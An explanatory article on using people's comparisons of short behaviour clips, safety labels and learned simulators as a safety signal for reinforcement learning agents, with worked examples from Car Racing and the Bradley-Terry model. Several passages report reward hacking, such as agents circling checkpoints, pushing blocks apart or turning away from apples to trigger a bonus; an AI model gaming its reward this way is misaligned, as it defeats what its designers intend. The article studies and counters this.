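# Comparing pairs of behaviour clips as a second, safety-related signal for reinforcement learning agents

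## Task rewards and a second signal for safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. A designer defines a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. This works well when the reward covers everything the designer cares about. In driving, robotics and other physical tasks, the reward often leaves something out, commonly safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives the example of a car rewarded only for reaching its destination, with no term for safety margins or aggressive driving. One remedy is to record short clips of the agent's behaviour, show them to people in pairs, ask which is better or safer, and train the agent on both the answers and the reward.

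### The reinforcement learning loop

The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and sends back an action, such as a steering angle and acceleration. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In most recent work the policy is a neural network that maps an observation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. The task reward is the number the designer has written for doing the task.

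Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most algorithms weight later rewards a little less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 a hundred steps from now counts for about 3.7. The environment and the policy are usually both partly random, so the same policy produces different runs, and the algorithm tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over all of them. It lets the agent act, identifies which actions led to higher returns, changes the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats.

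Because only the total reward counts, a few good steps can make up for a bad one. Behaviour that the reward has no term for affects training only if it helps or hinders the task.

### How a task reward can miss safety

Car Racing is a standard test environment in which the agent drives a car round a track that changes from run to run. To score driving in it, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a reward of +10 for each new tile of track and −1 for each step on the grass or the kerb. Leaving the road is the unsafe event. Now take two constructed clips of equal length, and ignore the discount:

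| Clip | New tiles | Steps on grass | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 7 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 68 |

Training on this reward pushes the policy towards clip B. A person who cares about safety picks clip A.

The reward's penalty for driving on grass is too small, since ten steps on grass cancel only what one new tile adds. To reverse the order of the two clips, the designer would have to set the penalty above 10 per step, since 70 − 2p falls below 50 only when p is greater than 10. This threshold depends on the pair. If the faster car had covered 12 tiles with the same two steps on grass, the penalty would have to exceed 35. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the order in both cases, but a car that has not yet learned to steer would then get the most reward by standing still.

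A real agent shows the same pattern. For comparison with their own method, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained an agent on this reward with DRQV2, an established algorithm for learning from images. The agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Its mean return of around 2,800 was the highest of the methods they tested in Car Racing, but the trained car still left the road at times. They attribute this to the objective, since the algorithm maximised the return and was not trained to minimise steps on grass.

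A proxy reward is a task reward that only approximates what its designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give two examples. Vehicles rewarded for a high average speed, as a stand-in for good traffic flow, may block highway on-ramps so that the cars already on the highway move faster. An agent in a racing game may circle through the checkpoints forever, collecting points, and never finish. They define a proxy reward as misspecified if the best policy for the proxy scores lower on the true objective than the best policy for that objective.

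Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many such cases to people misjudging how small rewards add up over a long run, as with the grass penalty above. Others arise because people fail to foresee which actions will earn the most reward, as when an agent exploits a bug in its environment. To fix the reward, the designer usually trains an agent, watches what it does, edits the reward by hand and trains again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this can work eventually, but that it is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that specialists in fields such as medicine or energy often lack.

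### What makes comparisons a second signal

A comparison is a person's judgement that one of two clips is better or that they are equal. Comparisons serve as a second, safety-related signal when the agent already has a task reward and the judgements add safety information that the reward omits or undervalues. For example, if clip B covers two more tiles than clip A but includes two steps on the grass, a person who picks clip A shows that the extra tiles were not worth the steps on the grass, without having to assign a number to the trade-off.

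Lin and Brown formalise this for a setting in which many people, with different goals but the same idea of what is unsafe, have compared clips. The agent ought to maximise r_new + r_share. Here r_new is the task reward, which the agent receives, and r_share is −K, for some large K, whenever the agent takes an unsafe action or enters an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe r_share directly, but the comparisons, which Lin and Brown describe as "a complementary safety signal", are evidence about it. In the example above, clip A still scores 50 and clip B now scores 68 − 2K, so any K above 9 ranks A above B, as the person did.

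Much of the better-known work instead uses comparisons to teach the whole task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had in mind tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which a good reward is hard to write. Their agent received no task reward, so the comparisons had to convey what the task was, what counted as progress and what counted as danger. When the agent also has a task reward, comparisons need to convey only what that reward leaves out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this may not be much, because corrections at a few points can be enough to restore good behaviour. Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained without a task reward, but they asked people about safety separately, so their experiments are still relevant to how well comparisons convey it.

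Demonstrations are another way to teach an agent what its reward lacks. A person performs the task, and an algorithm either copies the behaviour or uses it to infer a reward or a set of constraints that the person seems to have respected. The person must be able to perform the task well, which is hard when it involves controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. People comparing clips only have to judge behaviour, but each answer contains much less information than a full demonstration.

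A person can also watch the agent live and step in before it does harm. This protects the agent and anyone near it during training, but it needs constant attention, which Kazantzidis and colleagues consider infeasible in most settings. People give comparisons afterwards, from recordings, so comparisons can change what the policy becomes but cannot by themselves prevent the first accident. For example, a car has to drive onto the grass before anyone can reject a clip of it doing so. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoid this problem by producing the clips in a learned simulator, a model of the environment that they trained on recorded driving, where leaving the road damages nothing.

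### Cost, cost limits and three uses for the answers

Many safety methods measure safety separately from the reward. They give each step a second number, the cost, which measures how unsafe the step is, and they set a cost limit, d, the highest average total cost that a policy may incur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) formulates the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

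Suppose each step on grass has a cost of 1. Clip A then has a total cost of 0 and clip B a total cost of 2. A limit of 0 rules out driving like clip B, however many tiles it covers, and nobody has to decide how many tiles a step on grass is worth. A looser limit needs more care because it applies to the average cost over runs. With a limit of 1, a policy can drive on the grass like clip B in half of its runs and still meet the limit, as long as it drives like clip A in the other half. Its average cost is then exactly 1 and its average reward is 59.

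Someone still has to write the cost function, and that can be harder than writing the task reward. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of self-driving, where travel time to the destination is an easy reward to define. A cost function for aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking must account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. It also involves judgements on which people differ, and it can take a lot of computation even in a simulator. They therefore learn the cost function from people's feedback.

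Comparisons can enter training in three ways:

- They can correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the proxy reward and learn from comparisons a correction that they add to it at each step. In the car example, a correction below −9 on every step on grass, and zero elsewhere, would put clip A ahead.
- They can set a limit. Li and colleagues leave the task reward as it is, learn a cost from comparisons, and train the agent to keep that cost under a limit.
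- They can change the policy directly. Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, and nobody fits a separate reward or cost. Lin and Brown use methods of this sort, among others, to learn a collection of skills from comparisons. They then train a higher-level policy on the task reward alone, and this policy can act only through those skills.

The choice between a correction to the reward and a limit matters for safety. With a correction, a large enough gain on the task can still outweigh an unsafe step, unless the correction is very large. A limit prevents this, but setting one requires knowing whether a clip is safe enough. Comparisons alone don't provide this, because a person who prefers clip A to clip B has only ranked the two. Li and colleagues therefore also collect safety labels, which are yes-or-no judgements on whether a single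 clip is safe.

### How the idea developed

Statisticians and psychologists studied paired comparisons long before anyone used them to train agents. Thurstone published a model of such judgements in 1927, and Zermelo proposed another soon afterwards for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry arrived at Zermelo's model independently in 1952. The model gives each item a score, and the chance that people prefer one item to another depends on the difference between their scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its use in sports, wine tasting and, more recently, the development of language models. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls that his interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural scale and tasters do better with few samples at a time. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork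 from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons and the other chose it in seven, and Bradley attributes most of the apparent effect of diet to this disagreement.

Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues developed early forms of preference-based reinforcement learning around 2011 and 2012. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2012 method of Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs, which takes about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips, while Wilson's group used short clips but never tested their method with real human answers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, applied the approach to deep neural networks. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. They also taught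 a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Safety was already part of the motive, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warns that a simple proxy for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. But the comparisons in that work replaced the task reward rather than supplementing it.

Learned safety limits came later, and at first they were often based on feedback other than comparisons. Researchers inferred constraints from expert demonstrations or, like Chirra and colleagues in 2024, from safety labels on stretches of behaviour. That same year, researchers working on language models learned a reward and a constraint side by side, each from its own preference labels. In 2026, Li and colleagues combined comparisons and safety labels for agents. At the same conference, Lin and Brown tried to recover the shared safety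 standard without a separate safety question, using ordinary preferences, which mix people's goals with their sense of danger.

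## What the person is shown, and where the clips come from

People can reject only the behaviour they see, so the choice of clips limits what an agent can learn about safety from their comparisons. If no clip shows the car on the grass, the answers contain no information about driving on grass, however many people answer. Where the clips come from determines whether real accidents have to happen before people can reject the behaviour that causes them.

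### One query, step by step

Much later work builds on the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari video games. Their system had a policy and a reward model, which is a learned function that scores each step of behaviour. A single query went through these steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the system records the run.
2. The system cuts recent runs into clips, forms about ten times as many pairs as it needs, and selects a tenth of them.
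3. A person watches the two clips of a pair. Each lasts between one and two seconds, which is 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks.
4. The person gives one of four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are equal, or "can't tell". This takes three to five seconds on average.
5. The system stores the pair with the answer. A clear choice puts all the weight on the preferred clip and a tie splits it equally. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".
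6. The reward model adjusts to fit the stored answers, the policy trains on the new scores, and its next runs supply the next clips.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions, which Christiano and colleagues reproduce, were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they could see. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes, since a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. The instructions also set some priorities. For a simulated four-legged robot, standing upright came first, and speed only broke ties. In the shooting games, hitting an enemy was good and getting shot was "very bad". So the contractors' ranking of danger over progress came partly from the researchers' instructions.

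Labelling continued throughout training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were made at the start, on clips from an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it was half its initial value after two million frames and a quarter after six million. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable reward model to start from, and the later ones covered situations that only a better policy reaches.

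Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the task. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. Early comparisons could also miss behaviour that matters for safety. A car that has just learned to steer will take bends at speeds that no early clip shows.

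The procedure took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. People saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, so the choice of clips matters a good deal.

### How long a clip should be, and where it should start

In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues got much worse results from the same number of comparisons when people compared single frames instead of clips. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand any scene, so very short clips saved almost no time, while beyond a certain length the time they took to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth held, which may have been too short for some tasks. In Qbert, a game of jumping between blocks, their agent never got past the first level with human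 feedback, and they suspect that the short clips were confusing.

Safety adds a reason for longer clips. A 1.7-second clip of a car braking too late may end before the collision. But one answer about a long clip doesn't identify which steps were at fault. Chirra and colleagues study safety labels where a person marks a whole segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Their method then gives every step the label of its segment, so it wrongly classes a safe step as unsafe if that step appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, if a car brakes hard mostly just before collisions, hard braking will be classed as unsafe even though it is the right response. More data or shorter segments should reduce this error, but only labelling every step is guaranteed to remove it. Shorter segments also need more labels. A run of 1,000 steps takes 10 labels with 100-step segments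 and 100 labels with 10-step segments.

Clips are also harder to compare when they start from different states. The earlier method by Wilson's group could put the system into any chosen state, so two clips could start from the same one. Christiano and colleagues did without this ability, and their two clips almost never started from the same state. Suppose one clip shows a car covering seven tiles on a straight road, and the other shows a car covering four tiles in a tight bend without touching the grass. The second car may be better driven, but the first makes more progress. The person comparing them has to separate the quality of the driving from the difficulty of the road, and their answer doesn't record how they did it.

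A clip can also begin when the agent is already in trouble. If a car starts on the grass and steers back to the road, the clip contains both unsafe steps and sensible driving. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues told contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors were to treat the agent's play as average if it was already dead when the clip began, and as bad if the clip showed the death. Christiano and colleagues report that their method worked despite differing starting points, but they judged this by how well the agents did the tasks and did not measure safety separately.

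### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest way to choose clips is at random. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes drawing two recorded runs at random and then a random stretch of 100 steps from each. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also uses random pairs, drawn from the agent's own runs during training. Random choice needs no extra computation, but it wastes answers when danger is rare. If 2% of clips contain an unsafe event, only about 4% of random pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) contain one unsafe clip and one safe clip, or about 27 out of 700 comparisons.

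Christiano and colleagues tried to choose better pairs by looking for disagreement among reward models. They trained three models, each on a different random sample of the answers so far. Each model predicted which clip the person would prefer in every candidate pair, and the system showed the person the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. If models trained on much the same answers make different predictions about a pair, those answers are not yet enough to establish which clip the person would prefer.

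A more principled measure is the expected information gain, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes as the ideal. It estimates how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about what the person wants. Let p be the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip. The uncertainty of that prediction, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. With several reward models, the information gain is approximately H of their average prediction minus the average of their separate H values. Three constructed pairs show how it differs from variance:

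| Pair | Predictions of three models | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.0150 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 | 0.0128 | 0.112 |

All three models give each clip in pair 1 a 50% chance of being preferred, so both measures assign the pair no value. For pair 3, two models give the first clip almost no chance of being preferred, and the third gives it a real chance. Variance ranks pair 2 slightly above pair 3, but information gain ranks pair 3 well above pair 2, because the person's answer on pair 3 could rule out a model that made a near-certain prediction.

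Even information gain isn't quite the right target, because some uncertainty about a person's wishes makes no difference to how the agent will behave. The value of information measures only the improvement in the agent's final performance. Nobody computes it for realistic tasks because it would require averaging over all possible runs of the best policy for each updated reward model, as Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

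The evidence for disagreement-based choice is mixed. Christiano and colleagues compared it with random choice using simulated labels, which are computed from a known reward. On some tasks disagreement did worse than random choice, and they call their variance rule a crude approximation. Disagreement may also select pairs that are harder for people to judge, but the test can't measure this because a computed answer is as easy to produce for a confusing pair of clips as for a clear one. Chirra and colleagues add that neural networks are poor at estimating their own uncertainty, and that training several of them takes a lot of computation. In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues drew their pairs uniformly at random, although from clips that a person had made for the purpose by driving in a learned simulator.

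Chirra and colleagues propose novelty sampling instead, which requests feedback only on behaviour that nobody has judged yet. They built it for safety labels, so it selects single runs rather than pairs:

1. Multiply the list of numbers describing each state by a fixed random matrix and keep only the signs of the results. This turns the state into a short code of pluses and minuses, and similar states tend to get the same code.
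2. Count how often each code has occurred in the runs that people have already judged. A state is new if its count is zero.
3. Show a run to the person if it contains at least e new states, where e is a threshold set in advance.

This method needs no extra networks, and it automatically asks fewer questions as the policy settles into familiar behaviour. But it can miss dangers. A hazard that lasts fewer than e steps may not trigger a question. If the code is coarse, a near miss and a collision can have the same code, so the collision counts as familiar once a person has judged the near miss. Novel behaviour may also be uninteresting. When Reddy and colleagues generated driving clips to be as unlike the earlier data as possible, the clips showed a car standing still, because most of the data showed cars in motion.

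### When the clips come from the agent's own runs

When clips come from the agent's own runs, as in the 2017 protocol, the agent must have an accident before a person can judge one. A physical robot may then repeat the accident until the reward model and the policy have both changed. A better rule for choosing pairs would not avoid the first accident, because it can only select from clips of what the agent has already done.

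Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to collect apples on a platform with open edges. Even in the best case, with a penalty of −1 at every fall, the agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Penalties of −5 and −10 stopped the training from converging. Comparisons give a slower signal than a penalty at every fall, because the person answers some time after the fall and sees only a small share of the runs.

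Using existing recordings avoids new accidents during labelling, but the clips can then show only what earlier drivers or robots did. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that, without a simulator, running the resulting agent in the real environment may be the only way to estimate how safe it is. Another option is to draw alternative paths on a single camera image so that a person can compare them before anyone drives them.

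### Clips from a learned simulator

A learned simulator, usually a neural network that predicts what follows from each action, can show a person dangerous behaviour without the agent having to carry it out. Reddy and colleagues developed this idea into a method called ReQueST. A person labels every step of a generated clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. Once the reward model is reliable, the agent acts in the real environment by planning. It uses the simulator to predict the results of possible sequences of actions, takes the first action or actions of the best sequence, and plans again.

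ReQueST generates each clip to serve one of four goals:

- **Highest predicted reward.** These clips reveal behaviour that the reward model rates too highly, so a person can correct reward hacking before the agent acts for real.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** These clips add examples of danger, which are otherwise scarce. In Car Racing they showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible.
- **Greatest disagreement.** These are clips on which four networks, trained on the same labels, give different predictions. In Car Racing, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.
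- **Greatest novelty.** These are the clips that showed the car standing still.

Reddy and colleagues tested the goals by removing them one at a time. In Car Racing, results worsened most without the lowest-reward clips, which they attribute to unsafe states being rare in ordinary driving. In a simpler task, navigating on a flat map, only removing the disagreement clips made results worse. These tests used simulated labels and three repetitions each, but the Car Racing result suggests that gathering safety information should involve searching directly for dangerous states.

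A generated clip also has to make sense to the person watching it. ReQueST therefore maximises J + λ log p, where J measures how well the clip serves its goal, p is the probability the simulator gives the clip, and λ sets the weight on realism. On the map, clips generated with no weight on realism worked best. In Car Racing such clips were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues had to restrict the clips to movements that the simulator predicts.

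Their main safety result comes from the map. During training the agent started in one corner and a trap lay near the opposite corner, so its own runs rarely reached the trap. In the test it started beside the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned from real runs failed 75% of the time. When the test began from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than methods that used real runs. Because its clips were artificial, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise the trap without a single unsafe visit. But for this task Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand, and each clip was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. The result therefore supports the way ReQueST chooses its questions, but doesn't show that a learned simulator can depict danger accurately.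 In Car Racing they did train the simulator, on random driving, but they reported the reward without a count of unsafe events.

#### A test with people in a 3D environment

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with human data throughout. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the apple environment, with instructions to explore as widely as possible without falling off. Their 15,000 runs were used to train the simulator. Contractors then watched generated clips and gave feedback as reward sketches. A reward sketch is a curve drawn with the mouse, and its height at each moment shows how well the agent is doing. Contractors were told to drop the curve to its lowest value as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, even if an apple was within reach.

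The 700 sketches took ten hours. At four seconds an answer, a person could make about 9,000 comparisons in that time, but each comparison gives one judgement on two whole clips, while a sketch gives a score for every frame. Rahtz and colleagues did not test comparisons, so their results don't show which is the better use of the time. They did test ReQueST's original three labels, and the agent trained with those barely managed to eat one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few positive examples.

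Training with sketches involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors caused all of these falls by mistake while exploring, so more careful people could have brought the number close to zero. The safer agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

In a second version of the environment, the distance between two red blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The agent learned to push them apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, although that agent touched the blocks more often than it had fallen in the first version.

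Two details weaken the comparison. Rahtz and colleagues tuned the reward model by checking how agents performed in the real environment, but left those runs out of their count of unsafe events. They acknowledge that such tuning would not be available in a real-world application. They also added a hand-written bonus for eating apples, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then dropped suddenly. The agent sometimes earned this bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, a small case of the reward hacking the method was meant to avoid.

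#### Comparisons of simulated clips

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced labels and sketches with comparisons. Their method, MoP-RL, gets its clips as a by-product of planning. At each step, the planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts their results in the simulator and scores them with the reward model. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action of the final plan.

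Behaviour from later rounds scores higher under the current reward model than behaviour from early rounds. Once per episode, MoP-RL saves clips from every round and shows the person the pairs with the highest expected information gain to compare. Saving clips from every round keeps the two clips in a pair from looking nearly identical. Both clips start from the same moment of the same run, so the person doesn't have to allow for a harder road in one of them.

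Liu and colleagues present MoP-RL as safer because it needs less practice in the real environment. They compared it with PEBBLE, an established method that learns from comparisons without a simulator. In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. Before any comparisons, however, MoP-RL had used 1,000 runs to train its simulator and PEBBLE had used 150 for initial exploration, so the totals were 1,030 and 350. In a task where a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm, MoP-RL achieved a better reward but used 2,508 real runs in total, compared with PEBBLE's 250. MoP-RL needed fewer runs overall only in a maze that the agent saw as images, using 2,800 compared with at least 5,300 for PEBBLE, which never succeeded there.

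Safety depends on the type of run as well as the number of runs. In the simple maze, the data came from random actions. In the other tasks, it came from a policy with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which could easily be unsafe on a real robot. Liu and colleagues reply that one simulator can serve many users with different preferences, so the runs need not be repeated for each user. They did not count unsafe events, all their labels were simulated and free of errors, and they leave safety-critical tasks to future work.

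### What the simulator must already have seen

The three studies differ most in the data behind their simulators:

| Study | Feedback on simulated clips | Source of the feedback | Data for the simulator | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Good, unsafe or neutral for each step | Simulated labels | Map: none, rules written by hand. Car Racing: random driving | Map: none while learning the reward. Car Racing: no count |
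| Rahtz and colleagues | Reward sketches | Contractors | 15,000 human runs | 3 to 20 times fewer than ordinary training, all by contractors |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparisons | Simulated labels | 1,000 to 5,000 runs, random or seeking unfamiliar states | No count |

A simulator of this kind can be trusted only for situations that resemble its data, so Rahtz and colleagues tested whether that data must include accidents. They removed every run that contained an unsafe event, retrained the simulator on the rest, and collected new sketches on the clips it produced. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because the contractors had often walked close to the edge without falling, and the sketches penalised being close, so the agent could learn to keep away from the edge without any recorded falls.

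This works only if visible warning signs come before the danger. A car drifts towards the grass before it leaves the road, so safe recordings can contain the warning signs, but they contain much less about a tyre that bursts suddenly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing happens between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups and hoping that it carries over to porcelain. An agent may also avoid trouble by staying close to behaviour that people liked, but this fails if the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

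The simulator's picture quality is another limit. Apples in the generated clips flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero, the neutral value, whenever a clip was too blurred to follow. If the simulator renders a dangerous moment badly, the reward model may learn that the moment is harmless. In the 2017 protocol, a person would answer "can't tell" and the pair would be left out of the data. This avoids the false label but gives the reward model no information about that moment.

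## How choices become a learned score

A person compares two whole clips, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a score for every step. The reward model, usually a neural network, supplies those scores, although people never score individual steps. Christiano and colleagues train the network so that its scores better predict which clip people will choose.

### The formula and the loss

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the learned scores over clip 1 and clip 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

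P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The second form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and P is 73.1%. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly a prediction fits an answer:

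loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. With P at 73.1%, the loss is 0.313 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.313 if they choose clip 2. For a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.5, and the loss is 0.813. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the two clips' totals are equal, so training on ties moves the totals closer together. Training changes the network to reduce the sum of the losses over all stored answers.

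An answer has more effect when the model predicted it badly. In the example, choosing clip 1 pushes the totals apart with a strength of 0.269 (1 − P), while choosing clip 2 pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.731. Because the total is a plain sum, every step in a clip gets the same push on its score, so a single answer can't show which steps decided it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) makes this equal treatment explicit with a model that sorts steps into categories and divides the clip's score among them in proportion to the time spent in each.

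It takes several comparisons to identify the steps that matter. Suppose a driving model has two scores, w for each new tile of track and g for each step on the grass. Take clips A (five tiles) and B (seven tiles, two steps on the grass) from the Car Racing example, and add a clip C with seven tiles and no grass. If people prefer C to A, then 7w must exceed 5w, so w is positive. If they also prefer A to B, then 5w must exceed 7w + 2g, so g must be below −w. The first comparison shows that progress is good, and the two together show that people rejected B because of the grass.

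### Allowing for careless answers

In the basic formula, the chance that a person chooses the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the difference grows. With a difference of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. People press the wrong button more often than that, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of these random answers go to each clip, so the 73.1% in the example becomes 0.9 × 73.1% + 5%, or 70.8%. The prediction always stays between 5% and 95%, however large the difference.

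The adjustment matters most for the clips with the clearest danger. Suppose the model scores a crash clip 10 below a safe one and somebody picks the crash by mistake. Without the adjustment, that answer adds a loss of 10.0, which training can reduce by raising the crash clip's score. The adjustment lowers the loss to 3.0, and raising the clip's score then reduces it very little.

### The same formula with the sign reversed

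A cost model learns how unsafe each step is, so people should be less likely to prefer a clip with a higher total cost. Li and colleagues obtain a cost model by swapping the two totals in the formula. If C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of the clips, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is the logistic function of C₂ − C₁. For example, if C₁ is 1.0 and C₂ is 2.0, that chance is 73.1%. The loss is calculated as before.

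Mathematically, a cost model is a reward model multiplied by −1. It measures safety only because people are asked which clip is safer. If they choose the clip they like better overall, the "cost" will penalize slow driving as well as dangerous driving.

Li and colleagues also discount costs within a clip, whereas Christiano and colleagues don't, and so in effect assume that people don't care when in the clip something happens. With discounting, a collision at the end of a clip counts for less than the same collision at the start, so the formula doesn't fit a person who finds both equally bad.

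### No zero point

Adding the same constant to the score of every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. For example, adding 4 raises the totals of two 25-step clips by 100 each, so the difference between them stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that for this reason even an unlimited number of comparisons can't determine the constant.

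A cost model learned from comparisons has no natural line between safe and unsafe. A clip with a learned cost of 3 is worse than a clip with a cost of 2, but both may be harmless or both may be lethal. Christiano and colleagues shift their scores so that the average is zero. If most of the recorded behaviour is dangerous, a step with a score of zero is then dangerous too. A safety label on a single clip can help by setting a zero point that separates safe from unsafe.

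The constant also affects what the policy learns when runs can end early. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps unless the car crashes, and the model scores ordinary driving at −1 per step and a crash at −10. Crashing at once gives −10 and driving to the end gives −100, so the best policy is to crash at once. Adding 2 to every score makes driving to the end worth 100 and an immediate crash worth −8. The models with and without the added 2 predict the same choices between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues report that models of this type performed catastrophically in tasks that could end early until the team added a workaround. Researchers often avoid the problem by making all runs the same length.

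*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that comparisons constrain the order of clips but leave more than one way to divide a clip's score among its steps. A model trained on comparisons can therefore mistakenly give a low score to hard braking before a collision, just as one trained on safety labels can.

### Size comes only from disagreement

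In the example with clips A, B and C, any g below −w fits the answers. If w is 1, grass scores of −1.1 and −100 both put the three clips in the right order. But a clip with 12 tiles and two steps on the grass scores 9.8 with the first and −188 with the second. Clip A scores 5 with either, so only the second grass score would keep a faster car off the grass.

The logistic curve offers one way to estimate size, which is to see how often people make the opposite choice. A wide gap between two clips should produce fewer such answers than a narrow one. The table gives the difference in total score that best fits each share of answers:

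| Share choosing the safer clip | Gap, basic formula | Gap, assuming 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | No upper limit |
| 99% | 4.60 | No upper limit |
| 100% | No upper limit | No upper limit |

Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer an uneventful drive to one with a scratched door, and the same share prefer it to one with a fatal crash. The basic formula gives both events a gap of 4.6. Under the 10% assumption, the answers set no upper limit on either gap, so the sizes of the gaps depend on settings that restrain the network, such as a penalty on large weights. Most real pairs get only one answer, so the model has to estimate these shares from pairs that look similar.

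Comparing the scratch directly with the crash helps only a little. If 99 in 100 prefer the uneventful drive to the scratch and 99 in 100 prefer the scratch to the crash, the basic formula puts the crash 9.2 below the uneventful drive, twice as far below as the scratch. A policy trained on those scores would choose one fatal crash over three scratches.

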